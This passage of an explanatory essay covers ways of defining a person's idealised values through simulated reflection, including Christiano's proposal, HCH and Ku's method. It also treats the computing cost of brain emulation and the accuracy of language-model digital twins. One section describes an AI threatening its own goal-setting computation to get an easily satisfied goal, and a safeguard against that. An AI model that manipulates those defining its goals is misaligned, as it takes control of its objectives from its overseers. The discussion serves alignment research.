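Christiano is less worried about small errors in the model. He argues that further observations will rule out a slightly wrong simulation if it quickly starts to behave oddly, so the fragility of minds makes it easier to identify the right model of a person. This is convincing for behaviour that shows up often. But a month of recording cannot rule out a model in which the person loses all interest in animals in the fortieth year of solitude, and the result of a thousand years of reflection would depend on traits of that kind.

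The designers also have to decide how much of Dana's body to simulate. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger, which makes its author less charitable and less clear-headed. That is a reason to leave hunger out, but people's empathy seems to depend partly on their own capacity to suffer, which is a reason to include it. One compromise is a model that gets hungry but makes no decisions until it has eaten. The choice could matter a great deal for Dana, because a model that had never been in pain would be poorly placed to judge how much pain matters.

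### What the extended self could do

The second part of the definition is the reflection environment. Christiano gives the model an idealised computer with unlimited speed and memory, and lets it run almost anything. The extended self is the version of the person who reflects far longer than the actual person can. It could copy itself, simulate other people, and design the place where they all live.

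Gloor's lakeside house suggests how Dana's extended self might spend the time. The actual Dana went through her animals only once in each order, from the chimpanzee down and from the wasp up, so she could not separate the effect of order from that of her mood. Her extended self could make 200 copies of Dana as she was on the first morning and give each order to half of them. Suppose the copies who start with the chimpanzee give fish an average weight of 0.22, and those who start with the wasp give 0.06. With a hundred copies in each group, mood largely averages out, so the order explains most of the gap. The extended self could then tell 200 fresh copies about this result and repeat the test. If both groups now gave about 0.12, she would have found a weight that no longer depends on the order once Dana knows about the bias.

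She could look for other biases in the same way. To find out whether the silence of fish affects her judgment, she could add a cry to the film of a fish suffocating and show this version to half of her copies. If they give fish three times as much weight as the other half do, she has learned that sound influences her, although she still has to decide which group to believe.

She could also argue with a simulation of Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher who held that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer. A simulation built from his books would get some things wrong, but this would do little harm, since she can judge its arguments on their merits. An error in the model of Dana is more serious because, under the definition, that model's conclusion is her answer.

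Some of these experiments would trouble Dana's extended self, because a simulated fish accurate enough to settle her question might also be able to suffer. A participant in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation* raises the same problem on a larger scale, arguing that no moral person would simulate the whole Earth, because this would recreate all its horrors.

### Loneliness, pleasure and endless loops

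Another participant compares the proposal to kidnapping someone, locking them in a box and ordering them to spend the rest of their life on one obvious moral question. After ten years the person might be mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite, and an accurate simulation of them would do the same. Removing the parts of the brain responsible for boredom or resentment would not solve this, because the designers would then get someone else's answer.

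Christiano replies that the person would have unlimited computing power, and would probably begin by creating an extremely pleasant place to work and a community to work with. His critics think the danger would then arise earlier. Each choice about the surroundings affects the next, so small differences at the start could lead to very different results. Someone might simulate an attractive companion, drift into a life of artificial pleasure, and never return to the question. One critic thinks that building and organising a community while preventing one's own values from drifting is far too hard for one person.

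The designers could help by supplying more at the outset, as Gloor does with his house and its AI adviser. Dana's extended self would then be less likely to go astray in the first week. But whoever wrote the adviser would have some influence over where she ends up, which an empty room would avoid.

Unlimited computing power can also prevent the definition from giving any answer. If the extended self starts a program that never finishes and waits for its result, the whole computation never finishes, and Dana has no number to estimate. Christiano suggests a safeguard that lets the person run, without risk, anything that would take less than, say, a million years. He does not want this limit to be permanent, because the person should eventually be able to run computations of any length. A participant proposes adding an imaginary device that can always tell whether a program will stop. A definition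 that nobody intends to run can include such a device, though it makes the result harder to reason about.

The extended self would also soon realise that its situation was hypothetical, since nobody has an infinitely fast computer. Christiano says this would change his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. Someone with partly selfish values might use the process to benefit the simulated person instead of the actual one. Following Railton's question about the informed adviser, and defining the answer as what the extended self would want the actual Dana to value, at least makes clear whose values are at issue. Although it would have little to gain from lying about fish, an extended self that had stopped caring about the actual Dana could still give a self-serving answer.

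### Who can influence the number

Dana needs only a weight from the computation, whereas Christiano needed a goal for an AI. In his replies to the discussion of his proposal, Christiano describes the computation as outputting a single number, which the AI tries to maximise. Summaries often describe the output instead as a utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome.

This is puzzling because the computation takes no input, so its result seems as fixed as the millionth digit of π, whatever the AI does. The AI's behaviour and the result are linked because the extended self can simulate the AI. It could return a high number if the simulated AI behaves well and a low number if it behaves badly. The real AI reasons in the same way as its simulation, so it can expect a high number if it chooses to behave well.

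A participant objects that the AI could use this link to influence the deliberation. Suppose the AI would do something terrible unless the extended self chose a goal that was very easy to satisfy. The extended self would see the threat when it simulated the AI, and might give in. The goal would then reflect the AI's bargaining position more than the person's values.

Another participant answers that the threat works only if someone inside the computation is aware of it. At the start, the extended self should take no information from outside and should not simulate the AI. It should first work out what it values, then consider the AI only once it understands how to do so safely. The AI would still influence the final number, as it must if the number is to guide its behaviour, but it would not influence the people who decide how to calculate that number. This rule is sensible, but it depends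 on the extended self being patient enough to follow it and able to judge when it is safe to consider the AI.

Dana can use a version of the rule without any AI. If her extended self knew that a weight above 0.01 would send the money to the trout, it might be tempted to choose the cause first and the weight afterwards. She can specify that it must settle on a weight before learning how the actual Dana plans to use that weight.

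### Passing the question to a chain of later selves

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to get an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that no camera shows. It also sketches a different definition of utility that could be used if an AI could already answer clear questions about the consequences of its actions.

The new definition replaces the isolated person and the unlimited computer with a chain of people who would live ordinary lives in a world that their AI protects. Today's people pass the judgement to people in a possible future, whom they trust to judge a little better. Those people can pass it on again, and the last people in the chain say what they want to happen. Dana, for example, might trust the Dana of next month, who will have read more about fish. That Dana might trust the one a month later, and after 120 such steps the question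 would reach a Dana who has had ten more years to think.

Christiano gave two main reasons for the change. He was not sure an AI could reason about his original definition, which depended on the result of a vast abstract computation. The new version relies on easy predictions about people, and on predictions about the future that any AI seeking power should be able to make. He also worried that people in the original environment would be so unlike real people that they might reach bad conclusions. Ideally, nobody in the new chain could tell that they were not one of the real people, or have the odd experience of discovering that their job is to define an AI's goals.

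The new version has difficulties too. A long chain may lead to someone in a very unlikely future, whose world is so unfamiliar that the AI cannot predict what they would say. Christiano hopes to avoid this by choosing people who closely resemble those who will actually exist.

He has no clear answer to another problem, which arises when someone late in the chain realises that an earlier step was a mistake. If she reports this, the AI may choose a different future and she will never exist, so she has a reason to keep quiet. For example, the Dana of ten years from now might discover that she stopped caring about fish only because her new friends found it embarrassing, but like her life and her friends too much to say so.

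### Extrapolation, consultation and decoding the brain

Other definitions of idealised values don't require one person to think for centuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, proposed coherent extrapolated volition for humanity as a whole, though a version for one person is easy to describe. Christiano later proposed HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves. The philosopher June Ku proposed starting from a model of the brain and finding the decision algorithm it carries out.

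| Proposal | Input | Process | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2012 definition | A detailed recording of a person | A model of the person reflects with an unlimited computer | A number for an AI to make as high as possible |
| The chain of later selves | Today's people and predictions about their possible futures | People pass the judgement to later people they trust | What the last people in the chain want |
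| Extrapolated volition for one person | The person's present way of making choices | Idealisation by the person's own standards | What the idealised person would want |
| HCH | A question and a model of the person | Copies split the question up and consult further copies | An answer to the question |
| Ku's proposal | A causal model of the world and the brains in it | A search for the brain's decision algorithm and for what its basic standards imply | What the person should do and value |

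Yudkowsky's formula refers to what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* describes the method as working out how people actually make choices, and then improving that procedure by its own criteria. Dana wishes that her sympathy did not depend on how much noise an animal makes, so the extrapolation would remove this influence. But she also wishes she were less sentimental. One wish might raise her weight for fish and the other lower it, and the formula does not show how to combine them. (Yudkowsky also suggested ways to measure how far different extrapolations of the same person would disagree.)

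In HCH, nobody has to think for long. Let HCH_0(*q*) be the answer Dana would give to a question *q* after an hour alone. HCH_*n*(*q*) is the answer she would give after an hour in which she could put smaller questions to HCH_(*n*−1). For example, the Dana at the top might ask one copy whether fish feel pain, another whether equal pain counts equally, and a third how much of human pain comes from fear. Each copy could pass parts of its question further down.

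If every copy asks three questions and there are ten levels below the top, the number of copies, including the Dana at the top, is

1 + 3 + 3^2 + … + 3^10 = (3^11 − 1)/2 = 88,573.

Together the copies do about ten years of continuous thinking, but none works for more than an hour. Loneliness and drifting values are therefore much smaller risks than in the 2012 definition, and every copy remains close to the Dana who wrote the question. But some kinds of learning may not divide into hour-long sessions. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy works by repetition over a long period, and a change of character that takes years has no obvious place in HCH. The copies also share Dana's blind spots, so if it would never occur to her that silence affects her judgement, it is unlikely to occur to any of the 88,573 copies.

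Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including people's brains. Her method looks for a decision algorithm that matches the causal processes in a person's brain, explains the person's behaviour compactly, and charitably represents the person as reasonably rational. This algorithm contains the person's beliefs and desires, as well as the standards they use to decide what to value. The method then works out what those standards imply. For example, Dana's brain might contain a rule against discounting victims for being quiet, which she applies to children and dogs but has never thought of applying to fish. Ku's method would apply it to fish for her.

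This may give her standards more authority than they deserve. A questioner under the post *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that people's fundamental norms leave their moral views largely open, and that their surroundings, particularly competition for status, determine much of what remains. Some people may want to protect their moral views from further reflection because their friends admire steadfastness. If Dana were one of them, a faithful account of her standards might include a rule against changing her mind about fish. The same questioner likes that Christiano's 2012 design assumes less about what morality is, and under that design an extended self could at least reconsider the rule.

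### Choices that the definition leaves open

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano's proposal does not explain how to extrapolate values, which is the hardest part, and instead asks simulated people to find out. The author would rather have living researchers study how people make decisions and work out how to idealise them. One participant in the discussion replies that nobody yet has a workable plan for doing this directly. The objection matters less to Dana, who wants to know what her extended self would probably conclude and does not have to build that self. But writing the definition teaches her very little about fish, and she still has to get her evidence from the methods she has already used.

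*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes a more serious objection, that the technical details hide decisions about values. Instead of deciding what is right and wrong, the designers have to decide how long to run the simulation, and people have much weaker intuitions about that. Christiano would let the deliberation continue until he expects it to have settled. This is reasonable if it does settle, but a person can also settle on a mistake. According to *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, designs like Christiano's are risky partly because it is hard to test something one does not understand. Nobody has an independent record of the right answer to check the output against.

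Someone who can describe in advance how the deliberation might go wrong also cannot treat its output as right by definition. Dana would not accept a weight of zero from an extended self that had spent nine hundred years on artificial pleasure. She could add a rule against this, and another for the next failure she thinks of, but these rules would come from her present values. In practice, she treats the computation as evidence and would reject some of its possible results.

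She can measure how much her choice of definition matters by making an estimate for each one. Her present estimate of 0.33 rests on a 30% chance of adopting the principle that equal pain counts equally, which would raise her conditional weight from 0.1 to 1. Suppose she thinks that HCH, whose copies never get far from her present convictions, would adopt the principle with a probability of only 20%. With a thousand years and an unlimited computer, she puts the chance at 40%. With the same 90% chance that fish feel pain, her estimates are

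HCH: 0.9 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.25

Christiano's 2012 definition: 0.9 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.41.

Her present figure lies about halfway between them. She has no strong reason to prefer either definition, so she keeps it.

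## How much computing power the simulation needs

Dana can define her idealised weight for fish by a program that needs an unlimited computer, but anyone who wanted to run such a program would need a real one. Joe Carlsmith considers a fairly modest definition, on which what is valuable relative to a person is whatever ten copies of that person would want after thinking about it for a thousand years. The cost of running this depends mainly on how many operations a second each copy needs. (An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.)

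### Ten copies for a thousand years

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. Between them, ten copies would think for 10 × 1,000 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 3.2 × 10^11 seconds, so the total is

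3.2 × 10^11 × 10^15 = 3.2 × 10^26 operations.

AI companies already use computing power on this scale. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train its model Grok 4, and larger training runs have probably followed. By Carlsmith's figures, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could perform about 10^14 operations a second. A hundred thousand of these chips, costing $1 billion, could do the arithmetic for Dana's ten copies in a year.

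Running more copies of the person at once would not shorten a thousand years of thought. To finish in one year, each copy would have to run a thousand times faster than a human brain, which might not be possible. Extra chips increase the speed only up to a point, because the parts of a simulated brain have to keep exchanging signals and each moment of thought depends on the one before.

The figure of 10^15 is also very uncertain. Carlsmith mainly estimates how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance. On this basis, he finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and thinks there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He gives less weight to estimates that scale up from the retina or the visual cortex, and warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers.

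More recent papers have not settled how much computing power is needed. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, give or take a factor of ten, but describes this as a reference unit, not a claim that this much computing power would reproduce a human mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15, so it is not independent evidence for his figure.

### The detail that one person requires

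All these figures concern what a brain can do, but Dana needs a model that would reach the same conclusion about fish as she would. A program could match every human ability no matter how much weight it gave to fish.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, separate the two aims. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, while an individual emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. They estimate the cost at several levels of detail by multiplying the number of parts in the model, the operations needed to update each part, and the updates per second. At level 3, which tracks the average activity of groups of neurons, this gives

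10^13 connections × 1 operation × 100 updates = 10^15 operations a second.

Level 4 follows the signals of individual neurons. Level 5 adds the electrical state of small compartments within each neuron, which gives 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22. Level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals, and level 10 follows single molecules.

The table applies these figures to Dana's ten copies. For comparison, its last column uses LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe in *CerebroSim*. LineShine's 22,680 nodes have a combined peak of about 2.7 × 10^18 operations a second.

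| Basis of the estimate | Operations a second for one copy | Total for ten copies over a thousand years | Time on LineShine at its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of plausible range | 10^13 | 3 × 10^24 | 2 weeks |
| Carlsmith's central figure; level 3 | 10^15 | 3 × 10^26 | 4 years |
| Carlsmith, high end of plausible range | 10^17 | 3 × 10^28 | 370 years |
| Level 4 | 10^18 | 3 × 10^29 | 3,700 years |
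| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 3 × 10^32 | 3.7 million years |
| Level 5 | 10^22 | 3 × 10^33 | 37 million years |
| Level 6 | 10^25 | 3 × 10^36 | 37 billion years |
| Level 10 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^54 | 4 × 10^28 years |

(The level 4 figure is the one that Sandberg and Bostrom print. Their own inputs, 10^15 connections with ten operations each and a thousand updates a second, would give 10^19.)

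Level 3 matches Carlsmith's central figure, but it may be too coarse to reproduce Dana. At the workshop behind the roadmap, John Fiala suggested that capturing what is specific to an individual brain probably takes at least level 4, and other participants thought at least level 5. If they are right, reproducing Dana would take between a thousand and ten million times as much computing power as Carlsmith's figure for matching her abilities.

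These were the opinions of a few experts in 2007, and nobody yet knows which biological details matter. A copy too rough to preserve Dana's memories might still preserve her values. Her conviction that a newborn's pain counts fully, for instance, probably doesn't depend on the state of any single synapse. But her endpoint may depend on small differences in the strength of her convictions, which a rough model could easily lose.

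Even an excellent emulation would not follow the path the real Dana would have taken. Sandberg and Bostrom note that as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences growing until two systems diverge. They therefore ask only that an emulation stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original. In the notation *w* = *R*(*p*, *s*), the emulation reproduces the person *p*, but each run has its own circumstances *s*.

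The copies would also need bodies and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, and a detailed body about a hundred trillion. They treat this as negligible next to the computing power the brain needs, which is true from level 4 upwards. But if a brain needs only 10^15 operations a second, the body and surroundings could add half as much again.

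### Checking the reasoning

The amount of computation depends as much on the reflection procedure as on the brain. In HCH, where copies of Dana pass parts of a question to further copies, the number of sessions grows roughly in proportion to *b*^*d*, where *b* is the number of questions each copy asks and *d* is the number of levels below the top. With three questions and ten levels, there would be 88,573 hour-long sessions. At 10^15 operations per second, they would take about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the total for the ten copies. If every copy asked ten questions, about 11 billion sessions would take 4 × 10^28 operations.

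HCH has the advantage that many copies can work at the same time. If each copy sends out all its questions at once, the longest chain of copies, each waiting for the next, adds up to 11 hours of thought. A large enough computer could therefore finish the procedure overnight without running any copy faster than a real brain.

Carlsmith's full example includes a much more expensive rule. The ten copies may not take any step of reasoning unless another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about that step for a thousand years. Suppose each of the original copies takes one important step a day. Together they take about 3.65 million steps, and each review costs as much as the whole original procedure:

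3.65 × 10^6 × 3.2 × 10^26 ≈ 1.2 × 10^33 operations.

The reviewers could make mistakes too. If further copies had to check their steps in the same way, the total would be about 4 × 10^39, and each extra layer of review would multiply it by 3.65 million. Carlsmith uses the example to show that any stopping point seems arbitrary, since one can always ask for more copies, more years or another layer of review.

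Dana could avoid most of this computation by reviewing a random sample of steps. A hundred reviews would take 3.2 × 10^28 operations. If 3% of all the steps contained a mistake that reviewers would notice, the chance of the sample missing every one would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find mistakes that recur often, such as caring less about animals that make no sound, but it would probably miss a single mistake in year 600 that determined the answer.

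### What is missing besides processor time

Feng and colleagues have already simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. Their model has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other, and ran on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. They used magnetic resonance imaging to constrain its large-scale structure and a program to generate the individual synapses. A different set of generated synapses would match the scans equally well, so the simulation does not contain the wiring of any particular person.

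It also shows why the last column of the table is optimistic. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 operations a second, about 1% of the peak for the nodes it used, because neurons send many tiny messages to scattered destinations, and computer networks handle these badly. At that rate, even the version of Dana's procedure that assumes 10^15 operations a second would take about 410 years. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, conclude that memory and the connections between processors now limit large simulations more than processing power does.

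The bigger obstacle is getting information about the person. To map synapses, researchers usually preserve a brain after death, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph these with electron microscopes and trace the cells from one image to the next. The largest piece of human brain mapped this way is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked 104 of them. Images of an entire human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression methods reduce such data up to 128-fold, which would still leave at least 15 million terabytes.

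Dana could not have this scan while she was alive. A wiring diagram would show which of her neurons connect, but not fully how strongly they affect one another or how they change as she learns. To find that out, researchers would like to record the same brain's activity before slicing it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while capturing each neuron's individual signals. They expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals, so modellers will have to learn to infer how a brain works from its structure.

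Brain emulation still has far to go, even for small animals. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. Models now reproduce some of the worm's basic behaviour, and models of the fruit fly's brain predict how certain circuits respond. Researchers still haven't agreed on tests of whether a model is a faithful emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues want such tests to cover how well a model predicts ordinary activity, how it behaves in a body, and how it responds when researchers deliberately disturb it.

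A model of Dana that passed such tests could still go wrong in the third century of reflection, when there would be no real Dana to compare it with. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* mentions that emulations might one day provide a "ground truth" for human values. They could do so only if people had reason to trust them far outside the conditions they were tested in.

Imitating Dana's writing is much easier, but it doesn't solve this problem. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out. A model trained on Dana's diary would probably also invent what she would think of fish after a thousand years, because the diary doesn't contain that either.

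### Estimating a computation that nobody can run

Suppose researchers had built a trustworthy model of Dana, and she had enough computing power for 10,000 years of simulated thought, the amount in Carlsmith's example. She could divide them into ten runs of a thousand years or a hundred runs of a hundred years.

She wants to know how often she would adopt the principle that equal pain counts equally. If the true chance were 37%, an estimate from ten long runs would typically be off by about 15 percentage points, since √(0.37 × 0.63/10) ≈ 0.15. A hundred shorter runs would reduce the typical sampling error to about 5 points, but they would miss anything that happened in the last nine hundred years of the long runs.

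She could try to correct for this by looking at how the answers change over time. Suppose 16 of the hundred copies have adopted the principle after one year, 28 after ten years and 34 after a hundred. The increase halves from 12 to 6 with each tenfold increase in time. If this continues, 3 more will adopt it by the thousandth year, making 37. With a 90% chance that fish feel pain, her estimate is then

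E[*w*] = 0.9 × (0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × 0.1) ≈ 0.39.

The correction assumes that no new changes begin after the first century. If the copies tend to lose interest in animals around year 400, the short runs will not show it. Dana could keep one or two long runs to look for late changes, though two runs could easily miss a change that affected only one copy in ten.

No model of Dana exists, so her only runs are the evenings and months she spends thinking. She can still record her conditional weight after each one and see whether the changes are getting smaller. When she cannot run a process even in part, she can assign probabilities to its possible outputs, as she did to get 0.33.

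Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty. It assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what they know, including the output of any program fully specified to them. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, proposes a theory without this assumption. The theory uses an imaginary market in which a share pays $1 if a mathematical claim is true, for instance that a certain program prints a number above 0.01. The share's price is treated as the claim's probability. Prices count as reasonable if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

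Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can set such prices, and that the prices come to reflect patterns in the results of long computations before anyone could finish them. For example, if no efficient method can predict the digits of some sequence better than chance, the price of a bet that the next digit is a 7 will approach 10 cents.

The theorem supports Dana's practice of giving probabilities to the output of a fixed program, but can't supply the probabilities. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees apply to the long run, without setting a useful limit on how wrong a price may be today. A trader also learns from many similar questions whose answers eventually become known, whereas Dana has one question about herself and may never see the answer.

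### When the simulation may be a person

Even someone with enough computing power and a perfect scan might have moral reasons not to run the simulation. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person could be conscious and have interests of its own. Whoever ran it could then harm it by making it suffer or deleting it.

Sandberg and Bostrom list consciousness as a separate criterion of success, and say it is not obvious whether an emulation that behaved like the original would be conscious. If a simulated Dana is conscious, a procedure that needs less computing power can create more people. A hundred runs of a hundred years would create a hundred people and end them after a century, while HCH would create 88,573 who each exist for an hour. Carlsmith's rule of review would create more than 36 million people and require each to spend a thousand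 years on one step of an argument.

Dana might consent before anyone copied her, and the copies would remember doing so. That consent seems enough for an hour's work, but someone who agreed to a thousand years cannot have known what it would be like. A decent procedure would let the copies leave, but their departures could distort the result. Suppose 34 of the hundred copies would hold the principle after a century, but 30 copies ask to stop early, including 20 of those 34. Of the 70 who stay, only 14 (20%) hold it, and an estimate based on them would be 0.25 instead of 0.37. Dana could ask each copy for its view as it left, though some might have changed their minds had they stayed.

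A rougher model would be less likely to be a person, but if it could not feel pain, it might also give a worse answer to Dana's question. A trained model that predicts her answers without reproducing her brain would need far less computing power and would probably be less likely to have interests of its own.

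## Forecasting a person's considered judgement with trained models

A model learns to predict considered judgements from examples of them, which take a long time to collect. Dana's first figure for fish took her a few seconds, but a figure she trusted might take a year. In a project that the research organisation Ought ran with researchers at Oxford, a single training example could take five hours of thought and research, according to Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

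Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) report the project's results in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They hoped to save money by collecting many quick judgements and only a few slow ones. People's quick judgements are often close to their considered ones, so a model that learned when this is true could train mostly on quick judgements, which cost almost nothing to collect.

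### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

Participants worked on two tasks and gave every answer as a probability. In the estimation task, they judged whether one quantity was smaller than another (for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms) without looking anything up. In the fact-checking task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web.

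For each estimation question, participants had 15 seconds to answer, another 60 seconds to change their answer, and then another 180. For fact-checking, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, so even the slowest judgement took at most eight minutes. Evans and colleagues collected about 18,600 judgements on estimation and 8,000 on fact-checking.

Evans and colleagues then tried several algorithms. Collaborative filtering, which websites use to recommend songs, predicts a person's answer from the answers of people who have responded similarly. Neural networks were trained to learn useful features of both the people and the questions. A pooled regression modelled how everyone's combined answers to a question changed over time, without using information about who gave them. To imitate a cheaper dataset, they also hid most of the slow judgements during training.

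The table gives each method's average squared error in predicting slow judgements. For example, if a participant's slow judgement was 0.9 and the algorithm predicted 0.7, the squared error would be 0.04.

| Method | Estimation, all slow judgements available | Estimation, 97% hidden | Fact-checking, all slow judgements available | Fact-checking, 97% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
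| Collaborative filtering (best version) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

With all the slow judgements available, the pooled regression had 29% less error on estimation and 10% less on fact-checking than always predicting 50%. The regression was not given the identity of the person answering, so these results are not evidence that an algorithm can predict how one person's considered judgement will differ from another's.

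Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test of the idea, for three reasons. Quick and slow judgements were too similar, so there was little change to predict. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, partly because half the participants answered no more than about five questions. The algorithms also could not learn much from the content of the questions, because each task had fewer than 2,500 of them. Today's language models would probably handle the wording of the questions much better, but researchers would still need participants willing to think for longer and answer more questions.

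The questions were also factual, which gives a forecaster an advantage that Dana's question does not. People who think for longer tend to move towards the truth, so someone who knows the truth can partly predict where they will end up. When Evans and colleagues supplied the true answers and predicted the average response for true or false statements accordingly, the error on fact-checking fell to 0.112, lower than any of their algorithms achieved. Nobody can look up the right weight for a fish's suffering. Evans and colleagues point out that their method doesn't require a true answer, and they began collecting researchers' opinions of how useful various papers were to them, but did not get enough data.

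### Imitating one person with a language model

A language model predicts how a text continues. Researchers can make it imitate a particular person by giving it a record of that person and asking how they would answer a new question. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further) on recorded answers. Many papers call the result a digital twin.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used a language model to imitate 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and their views on social issues. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. For each test question, the researchers gave the language model the person's whole transcript and told it to imitate them.

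The participants and their imitations answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The imitations chose the same answer as their person 68.85% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the first percentage by the second and reported an accuracy of 0.85. They did this because an inconsistent person is harder to predict, so a low raw score could reflect the person's inconsistency as much as the model's mistakes.

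A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose that Dana, asked whether fish farms should stun fish, says yes on 80% of days and no on the rest, at random. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, so its accuracy divided by her consistency is 0.80/0.68 ≈ 1.18. The model has identified her usual answer but has learned nothing about whether she would still give it after a year of study.

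A stranger could also guess many of the answers. When Park and colleagues gave the model only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, it scored 0.71. Using the interview closed about half the gap between this score and the participants' own consistency. Even with only a random fifth of the transcript, the model scored 0.79.

As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) emphasises, the study used questionnaires and prescribed tasks, and did not follow people over time. The two-week interval showed how consistent participants were when nothing in particular had happened to change their views, whereas Dana wants to know what would happen to hers if she studied and reflected.

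### How much the model knows about the individual

Park and colleagues did not publish their interviews, so other researchers could not use them to build their own digital twins. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, created a public dataset for this purpose. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background, and later repeated some of them. Digital twins predicted the answers to held-back questions with 71.72% accuracy, compared with 81.72% for the participants' own repeated answers and 59.17% for random guessing. The twins were therefore 88% as accurate as the participants, while guessing was 72% as accurate. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a person's own consistency scores 100, the twins score about 56.

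In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and asked their twins the same questions. They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to its person's. They also measured the correlation across people, which is high if people who give higher answers than others have twins that give higher answers than other twins.

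| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

More than 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic facts, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The answers improved the correlation slightly. Peng and colleagues tried several other models and settings, and the highest correlation they found was 0.232.

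Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations because they calculated them across questions for each person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates the two measures. The difference matters for Dana because nearly everyone thinks it is worse to hurt a dog than a fish, and a fish than a lettuce. A twin that reproduced only this ranking would match Dana's pattern of answers well, but it would also match almost anybody else's, so it wouldn't show her whether she cares more about fish than her neighbours do.

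Someone who knows the correlation across people can correct for a twin's weakness. Suppose that people rate their concern for fish from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. Their twins' ratings average 60, with a standard deviation of 10. Dana's twin answers 80, which is two standard deviations above the twins' average. With a correlation of 0.2, the best linear prediction for Dana is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above the human average:

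50 + 0.4 × 20 = 58.

The prediction would have been 50 without a twin. Using the twin reduces the standard deviation of the prediction error only from 20 to 19.6, so almost all the uncertainty about Dana remains.

The narrow spread of the invented twins' answers is realistic, because in the 19 studies the twins' answers varied less than the humans' for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. Correlations between the twins' and the humans' answers were lower on political questions and on questions where people want to make a good impression, and higher on questions about helping others. Dana's question about fish could fall into any of these groups.

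A low average error can hide the same problem. If most people score about 3 on a personality scale from 1 to 5, a model that predicts 3 for everyone will seldom be far off. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personalities from their writing, and found that many models made nearly the same predictions regardless of who the writer was. GPT-4 did better on some traits.

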